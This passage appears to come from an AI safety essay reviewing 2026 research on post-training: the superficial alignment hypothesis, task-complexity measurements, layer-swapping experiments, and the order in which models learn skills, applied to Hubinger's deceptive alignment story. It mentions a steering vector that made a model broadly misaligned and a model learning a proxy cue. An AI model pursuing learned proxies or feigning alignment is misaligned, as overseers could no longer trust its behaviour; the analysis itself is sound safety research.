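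The research version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches them which format and style to use. The hypothesis is supported by evidence that about 1,000 examples can be enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work that identifies the final layers as critical for following instructions.

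*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the hypothesis measurable. It defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. Nobody can compute this exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take up about 14 gigabytes, roughly 90,000 times as much.

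In the same experiments, getting the best performance from a model that was only pretrained could take a program of megabytes to gigabytes, while post-trained models reached it with far shorter programs. Even a short program can have large effects. An instruction to do the opposite of whatever the user wants fits in under 100 bytes. In the experiments on bad medical advice, adding a single vector to a model's internal state made it broadly misaligned.

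The change also extends below the top of the network. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training by asking them whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could tell the texts apart well, but the models could not do so in their answers, which often ranked the texts the wrong way round. On average, post-training made the answers slightly worse.

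To find out which layers carried the change, Laubrock combined the early layers of one version of a model with the later layers of another. In the two models for which developers had released intermediate versions, the early layers carried it. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training improved the answers through the middle layers. In both cases, post-training mainly changed how the model used information it already represented.

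Post-training also affects more than style. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with people in psychology experiments. Post-training made models match human behaviour less closely in every domain tested. The gap was wider in newer generations, even though the pretrained models kept getting closer to people.

The hypothesis is therefore partly right about knowledge and wrong about location. It is largely irrelevant to the safety conclusions, because a small addition to what a model knows can greatly change what it does, and a change in early layers can be as easy to undo as one in late layers.

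### Do models learn simple proxies first?

Hubinger's story about deceptive alignment starts with a model that learns simple proxies before it understands the intended goal. This is a claim about the order in which a model learns things during training. The idea that layers progress from simple to abstract makes the story sound natural, but that idea is about where a trained network represents things, so evidence for either claim is not evidence for the other.

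*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked the order in which models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones during pretraining. One composite task was to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the right ending and capital letters. Models learned to copy first, then to make simple changes to words, and much later to do multi-step arithmetic. The order was similar even between models trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders.

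In 54 of 76 comparisons, models learned the composite task no earlier than its parts. In 19 they learned it before one of the parts, and in three before both. The similarity between models dropped substantially when the researchers defined success as a share of each model's best score instead of a fixed level of accuracy. Simple skills tend to come first, but Liu and colleagues point out that what counts as simple is often unclear.

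This supports Hubinger's premise only in part. A language model has already learned a great deal about honesty and what people want before post-training begins. The intended concept may therefore be available from the start, along with many proxies, and the order in which the model learned them doesn't determine which one post-training will reinforce. The premise better fits an agent like the one in CoinRun, which learned its concepts and its goals from the same rewards.

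Even if a model has the right concept, training may not use it. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data to teach it to recognise AI writing. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it now tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. It had apparently learned a cue that distinguished human from AI writing in news but indicated the opposite in chats. Tests on more news would have shown only the improvement.
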